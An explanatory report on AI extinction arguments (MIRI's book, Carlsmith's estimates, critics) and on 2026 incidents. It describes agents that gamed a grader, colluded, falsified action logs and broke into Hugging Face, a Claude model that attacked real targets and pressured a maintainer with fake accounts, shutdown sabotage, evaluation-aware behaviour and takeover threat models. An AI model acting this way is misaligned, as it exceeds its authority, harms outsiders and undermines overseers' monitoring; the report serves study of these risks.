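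The title is a conditional prediction about what happens if anyone, whether a company, an army or a democracy, builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments soon respond aggressively. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, with the necessary chips kept in a limited number of monitored places. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

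The argument has five premises:

1. AI capability does not stop at the human level.
2. Very capable systems pursue goals.
3. Training does not reliably give them the goals their developers intend.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down.
5. In a conflict with a much more capable opponent, people lose.

### Capability beyond the human level

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. Evolution could not easily enlarge the brain, because babies have to pass through the birth canal, but a company that wants ten times as much computing power can buy more chips.

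MIRI's clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and played better than any person within three days.

Few critics now claim that AI cannot surpass human ability. They more often dispute how quickly it would do so. MIRI's essay *The Problem* asserts that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips people at it almost immediately. In an online discussion of the essay, a critic replied that this was false of chess, mathematics and writing code, among other things. Chess programs took about four decades to get from their first full games to beating the world champion in 1997. A defender of the essay conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic" but stood by the basic point.

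The concession is compatible with the premise, which requires only that progress continues. But the concession matters later in the argument, because if AI progressed slowly past the human level, people would have years to study systems that are dangerous but not yet unbeatable.

### Goals or habits

MIRI uses Stockfish, the leading chess program, as its example of a system with a goal. If an opponent blocks its attack, Stockfish finds another one, and nothing the opponent does will make it play below its full strength. MIRI means that such a program keeps adjusting its actions to bring about one particular outcome, not that it has desires.

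MIRI uses "pursuing a goal" to mean continuing to look for a way to succeed after setbacks. Suppose a company asks an AI system to develop a malaria vaccine. Trials will fail, suppliers will go bankrupt and regulators will ask for more data. A system that stopped at the first setback would be nearly useless, so the company will pay for one that keeps looking for another way.

One objection is that training produces habits more than goals. A language model has learned an enormous number of responses, and what looks like a goal may be a routine that worked in similar situations. Habits tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas a system with a goal would find new ways to reach it.

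When an AI model resists being shut down, it is hard to tell whether it has a goal of staying switched on or a habit of finishing tasks. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model. The habit would explain most of these results about as well as the goal.

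MIRI answers that the distinction fades as tasks get longer, because nobody can complete a long project by routine alone when unexpected things happen. A system that can run a five-year vaccine programme, for example, must be able to anticipate new obstacles and keep going. This is a convincing argument that such a system would persist within a task. But an agent could work doggedly on a vaccine on Monday and on tax returns on Tuesday, with no aim that connects the two. The case for extinction depends on some systems having aims that last long enough to be worth a struggle with humanity. Longer tasks make such aims more likely but do not guarantee them.

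### Whether training installs the right goals

A language model's goals come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than from code that programmers write. The book's online resource for its second chapter therefore describes modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Many different goals could produce the same scores, and developers cannot yet reliably tell which goals a model has.

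In the vaccine example, the company might score the system on antibody levels in blood samples. The system might then learn to protect people from malaria or to raise antibody readings. The two would look identical in training. Later, a more capable system might discover how to raise the readings without protecting anyone.

Researchers distinguish two ways that training an AI can go wrong. The company fails at outer alignment if it chooses the wrong target, such as antibody readings when it wanted health. It fails at inner alignment if the system ends up pursuing something other than the target it was trained on. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and illustrates it mainly with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led people to nourishing food in the past, but now it also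 leads them to junk food.

Language models provide the best objection to this premise. They are trained on a vast amount of human writing, can interpret the word "kindness" as people do, and usually behave helpfully. The old story of a machine that follows an order literally because it doesn't understand what people care about now looks out of date.

MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. This reply draws on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing but would not convince it that it ought to win. But the thesis only concerns what is possible. As Carlsmith notes, intelligence and particular goals might still go together in practice,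 for example because AI systems are trained on human writing.

Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept the objection. Their online answer, *If AIs are trained on human data*, begins "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the problem to monkeys trying to type *Hamlet*. Asking for only the first act and correcting the typing errors would make the monkeys astronomically more likely to succeed, but they would still have no realistic chance.

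The comparison is circular because it works only if goals that people could live with are about as rare as Shakespeare among random letters, which is the claim critics deny. Developers also choose the training material, test the result and train again, which evolution could not do. MIRI agrees that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both tend to find simple solutions that work just well enough.

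Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that helpful chatbots do not reassure him, again because of the analogy with evolution. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, he and Yudkowsky argue that training a young AI to behave well has little bearing on what it will pursue once it matures. That may be too strong, since few parents would call upbringing irrelevant to what a person values, even though it does not fully determine it.

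### Correcting mistakes

Engineers rarely get a complicated machine right the first time. They made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and AI developers have improved their systems through trial and error. So perhaps developers will learn from early failures how to align later systems.

MIRI thinks this will stop working when it matters most. A system that cannot take over has a good reason to behave well whatever its goals are, since misbehaviour would get it retrained or switched off, but that reason disappears once it can take over. MIRI compares this with testing a candidate for high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. Developers have to succeed before an AI first has a real chance to take over.

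Carlsmith is more hopeful. He imagines people containing a series of increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure. In response, companies recall products, and governments pass laws or agree on bans. He points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have mostly refrained from human cloning.

But he describes how correction could fail. Capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures. Safe systems might be slower or more expensive than risky ones, so that careful companies lose customers to careless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release because open defiance was still too risky. Developers would then correct only the systems they caught, leaving hidden problems in the others.

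This disagreement is largely about how much more capable the first AI system able to escape control would be than the one before it. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, people will learn a lot about the next system from one that nearly escapes. But if AI research speeds up so much that several generations pass in a few months, they may not have time to apply what they learned.

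### Why most goals lead to power

A student who wants to become a surgeon and one who wants to sail round the world both need money and need to stay alive. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, another of the book's online answers, expresses the idea with the phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

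More laboratories, money and computing power could help the vaccine system. It would not finish the vaccine if its operators switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even with no instinct for survival.

Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the clean-up. A capable system that resisted correction would be an adversary that responds to people's attempts to stop it.

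However, power can be useful without being worth the risk of seizing it. Suppose the system already has a 99 per cent chance of finishing the vaccine. Taking over a country could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. If the attempt had a 2 per cent chance of failing and getting the system switched off, it would make success less likely. Instrumental convergence is therefore most dangerous when a goal is open-ended, such as raising antibody readings as much as possible for ever, because more resources would always help. Developers might also train out the worst methods, such as violence, even if they did not completely fix the system's goals.

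MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence that had taken power might then kill everyone. People use land, energy and materials that it could use for something else. They could also threaten it, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals. And its construction projects might produce so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable. MIRI compares people to crabgrass on a building site, which builders destroy without having anything against it.

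Some economists would reply that even a superior producer gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the superior producer may gain more by taking the weaker one's resources. Suppose a woman's work is worth $20 a day to the AI, but the land and energy that keep her alive would earn it $50 a day if it used them to run computers. The AI gains more by trading with her than by ignoring her, but it gains most by taking the land and energy. People treated horses in much this way after cars arrived, and the horses that remained survived mostly because people were fond of them.

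The horses also suggest a way for people to survive. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has argued in exchanges with Soares that an AI might spare humanity if it cared about people even very slightly, since this would take only a tiny share of its resources. Soares doubts that training would produce even this much of the right kind of care. Even if Christiano is right, people could still permanently lose control, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

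### Whether people would lose

MIRI expects people to have no more hope of beating a superintelligent AI in the real world than they have of beating Stockfish at chess. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small country of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. Each would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week.

MIRI acknowledges that thinking is only part of science. Suppose a weapons project needs a year of thought and a year of waiting for experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than humans would finish the thinking in 53 minutes, but the experiments would still take a year, so the project would go only about twice as fast. MIRI replies that a fast thinker would plan like the designers of a space probe, who run cheap simulations because every real test is expensive. It also expects a superintelligence to prefer tiny machines or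 engineered microbes, because it could test them quickly and they could copy themselves.

In theory, one gram of self-copying material would become a billion tonnes after 50 doublings. Ordinary bacteria can double in less than an hour, but they have not covered the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. An engineered organism might avoid some of these limits, but nobody knows how many.

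Carlsmith lists less exotic ways for an AI system to gain power. It could pay, persuade or blackmail people, and it could gain a great deal of power peacefully by selling useful services. Governments and armies may also give AI what it needs, so this premise becomes more plausible as people delegate more authority.

Chess also gives some reason for hope. A strong human player can beat Stockfish if the program starts without its queen, because a large enough material advantage can outweigh better play. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the resources. A system can also be far better than people in general and still have a weakness they can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat a superhuman Go program in 14 games out of 15 with a strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. MIRI would reply that a superintelligence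 would not start a conflict until it was ready, and that it could try several plans at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

Other AI systems might also oppose a misaligned AI. Companies could use some systems to monitor others, and a system with different goals would have its own reasons to resist a takeover. This defence is strongest if the systems are about equally capable and fail in different ways. Systems with similar training may share faults. Carlsmith adds that AI systems with quite different objectives might find it easier to co-operate with each other against people.

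*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which looks back on the book's first year, describes swarms of agents that co-ordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Their co-ordination weakens the assumption that AI systems will check each other by default. But these agents emerged within one company, OpenAI, and systems from rival developers might behave differently if instructed to catch each other.

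### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify a similar argument by estimating the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

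| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause very serious harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
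| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by this route, though such a catastrophe need not mean extinction. The figure depends heavily on the two estimates of 40 per cent. If both are 80 per cent, it rises to about 21 per cent, and if both are 20 per cent, it falls to 1.3 per cent. Changing the first two estimates has less effect. Raising both to 95 per cent, perhaps because of how far AI has come since 2021, gives only about 9 per cent. So even a reader who is sure that powerful AI is coming has to decide how hard alignment is and whether people can correct their mistakes.

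Carlsmith called his estimates unstable and subjective. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. When he tried high-end values for every premise, he got about 40 per cent.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of the premises biases the estimate downwards. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and these small doubts compound. If the right figure for each of six premises were 90 per cent, the total would be 53 per cent, but a cautious forecaster who said 80 per cent each time would get 26 per cent. It is also hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had already come true. Anyone who assumes that misaligned AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage, for example, should probably be much more worried about what comes next. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that the premises leave out.

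Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Donald Trump's successful bid for the Republican nomination, which the statistician Nate Silver divided into six stages in 2015. Silver gave Trump roughly even odds at each stage and arrived at a 2 per cent chance of winning.

Because of this problem, Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave him about 5 per cent. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though he already knew the first answer when he worked out the second. The same bias can also make the risk look too high. Soares has argued that a good outcome requires many things to go right. If it required five things, each with a 70 per cent chance, humanity's chance would be only 17 per cent. Splitting an outcome into stages and multiplying their probabilities makes that outcome look unlikely, so the choice of which outcome to split deserves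 as much suspicion as the numbers.

### The reviews and the evidence

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, according to MIRI, and won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

Reviewers who took the danger seriously often criticized the book. Transformer's *Book Review* says it should be a wake-up call but is a chore to read. In *More Was Possible*, Collier judges it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that are not fully explained. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander notes that most people in AI safety, including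 him, are uncertain. Clarity may help win public attention, but it is not evidence that the premises are true.

Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the matter is still open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the most hostile of these critics, call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but fault its evidence. They have a stake in the question, since they run a company that aims to automate work and their critics tell them it will destroy the world. Still, it is fair to ask whether the argument can be falsified, and the answer differs by premise.

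Experiments can test the first two premises fairly directly. Researchers can measure whether AI outperforms people at a task, and whether an agent keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles. Experiments can partly test the third premise. In 2024 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment showed that hidden harmful behaviour can survive such training, but not that it would arise by accident.

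Researchers can also partly test the fourth premise by giving a model an opportunity to copy itself or avoid a shutdown and seeing what it does. However, the model may recognise the test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists such situational awareness as a precondition of the danger. Misbehaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence for the premise than good behaviour is against it, because a cautious misaligned model might behave in the same way as a well-aligned one.

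Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence with a real opportunity to take over would try to do so and succeed. MIRI itself says that theories of how such a system would behave can be tested only once in the real situation. The prediction may still be true, and a government would be foolish to ignore a danger merely because it could not test it in advance. But confidence above 90 per cent has to rest mainly on analogies with evolution, chess and horses, each of which differs from the real case in some important way.

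People also disagree about another kind of evidence, Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a discussion of his earlier arguments, one participant complained that people now say his model merely allowed a past scenario that had sounded like a prediction. Another pointed to a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky left open how fast AI would advance but stressed the need to prepare for the fastest plausible case. That advice is sensible but hard to score as a forecast.

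In their anniversary article of September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed to agents that could automate hours of programming, an Anthropic model that could hack as well as a nation state's specialists, and the agents that had broken loose from OpenAI. These developments support the premises about capability and persistence. The agents' efforts to acquire resources and internet access also fit the premise about power, though an agent may do this only to cheat on its current task. None of these cases tested whether people would lose to a superintelligence, because the systems were not superintelligent and people could still shut them down.

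## The 2026 incidents with AI agents and the call to slow down

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. Neither company intended its models to attack real targets.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a given software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

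On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models had got out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, before anyone connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, entered an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

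The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff had conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation showed that roughly 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

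The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags by cheating, but they expected the automatic grader to check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags at the start.

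OpenAI's July announcement described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, but METR's involves more planning. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, although *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

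Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called what it saw on the message board "clearly unethical".

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or remedies, so the evidence on those comes only from OpenAI.

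Some of that evidence is reassuring. OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

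In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but for weeks it did not know that it needed to. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed.

### Anthropic's models and a British test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so the models had not escaped from anything.

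The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated and published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic cautioned that three isolated cases could not establish that newer models behave better.

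Anthropic found "no evidence" that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore blames the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

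That explanation does not fit the incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for a hacking test in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) recounted, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening its security, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

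AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. This counts against treating the incidents as honest mistakes, because bad information alone doesn't explain why a model would act against a correct answer it is able to give.

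Meta disclosed a similar case in August, ABC7 New York reported, and OpenAI published six more incident reports, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In May, before the July cases, METR had documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reported. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that tens of thousands of security incidents were under investigation in September. That figure is hard to interpret, since an "incident" might be anything from a break-in to an agent opening a file it should not have.

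### A warning shot or a laboratory accident

These cases show that AI agents can knowingly exceed their instructions, work together to do so, and harm outsiders, all without any person directing them. The implications for more capable systems are open to interpretation.

OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The most worrying thing about it may be that nobody gave the agents a hostile aim, and they stood to gain only a better score on a test. They collected passwords, computing resources and allies because these helped them get that score, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. A more capable system with a more important task would have the same reasons to collect them and would be better able to do so. The agents also adopted goals from each other, so one agent's bad idea could spread to hundreds that would not have had it on their own.

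Sceptics can answer that people had asked these models to hack, removed safeguards and given some of them impossible tasks. The agents were trying to get a grade, not power over people. They got in each other's way and spent days trying to beat a check that did not exist. Hugging Face's defenders contained the intrusion, and OpenAI shut the tests down. On this view, the right response is better laboratories, as it was after early accidents with chemicals or aircraft.

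The sceptics are right that no investigator found an intention to harm humanity, and that nothing the agents did suggests they could have defeated it. The incidents also fall short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people regained control without extreme effort or loss. But the fact that the safeguards were off is not very reassuring. Companies test dangerous abilities before release because they do not yet know what a model can do, and those tests have to bring out the model's full abilities. A new and unusually dangerous model is therefore likely to run first under the weakest safeguards, unless the laboratory itself is secure.

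### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less likely to break out of its test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figures from a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened environment and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it.

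| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 per cent is large, but the gap between the two newer models is too small to mean much. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But it also found that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the model's output than in that of Anthropic's other recent models, which makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

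AISI tested a pre-release version and found that in 96 per cent of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and states that "Alignment is not solved". AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed in October about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

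This matters because a model that suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, and always behaves well when it does, could break the rules in 78 per cent of the remaining cases and still have an overall violation rate of only 3.1 per cent. This is an extreme, invented case, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like this. The two real figures come from different tests, and a model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does.

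A better measure is how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects a decision. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audits, in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the effect made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better than usual, but in July Mythos 5 behaved worse because it had concluded that its victims were not real.

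### From the employees' letter to Amodei's delay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

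The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask them to do so now, which made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but wrote that the need to pace AI would come "at some point in the future".

The Hugging Face incident was the first security breach Altman had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma like this, each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone mostly gives its competitors a lead. If every company reasons this way, they all keep racing, including those whose leaders would rather slow down.

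On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for the industry to slow down. He warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with badges, laptops and much the same access as employees. The companies would co-ordinate with help from the United States and other democracies, which would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting evaluators.

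Altman supported the call but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a co-ordinated slowdown, and some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The division matters because if one well-funded competitor stays out of an agreement, the others have a reason to abandon it.

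In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each model before it influences its successor. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so such a rule could still take effect before a model can do so. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

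Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

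Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks Anthropic gave up. The effect may be so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. The delay gives the world very little extra time by itself, but it may still be worthwhile if Anthropic makes its own model safer in that time or persuades others to do the same.

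### The American bills, the Paris Call and the UN appeal

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

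Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have no fixed rules to meet before the regulator intervened. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator leverage over products, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

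The SAFE AI Act addresses the July incidents better. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim in Hugging Face's position could presumably seek compensation. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is too long if Amodei's warning about the internet is right. The current Congress also ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

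Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. Prompt alerts could help, since Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

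On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such an appeal could bring in China and the United States, which the Paris Call did not. But a secretary-general cannot make governments negotiate, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to hold countries to the deadline.

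## The case that AI is a normal technology and the warnings are overblown

People who called for a slowdown after the 2026 incidents assume that AI could soon become far more powerful and change the world within a few years. The most influential argument against this assumption is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society and remained tools that people controlled.

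Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is unlike a new species and that people can stay in charge of it without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. The word is easily misunderstood, and they do not mean that AI is trivial. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, counts the potential for misunderstanding as a strength because the "constructive misinterpretation" gets people talking.

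### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, with the slowest adoption where mistakes are most dangerous. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limits on speed. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption puts the products to use. Suppose researchers invent a model that can assess disability claims. A company still has to make it work with a benefits agency's 30-year-old database, and the agency has to buy it, test it, take legal advice and train its staff. The largest gains come only when the agency reorganises its work around the new tool. Similarly, factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s often waited decades for a big rise in output, because they first had to redesign their buildings.

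They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 5,000 years ago but vastly more power, thanks to tools and institutions. An AI system that outthinks everyone would still need money, permissions and access, and it would face people with AI tools of their own. This reasoning leads them to predict that AI will not do much better than trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

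On this view, institutions decide how much power AI gets. An organisation can restrict what a system can access, log its actions, audit it and install automatic cut-offs, as it would with dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

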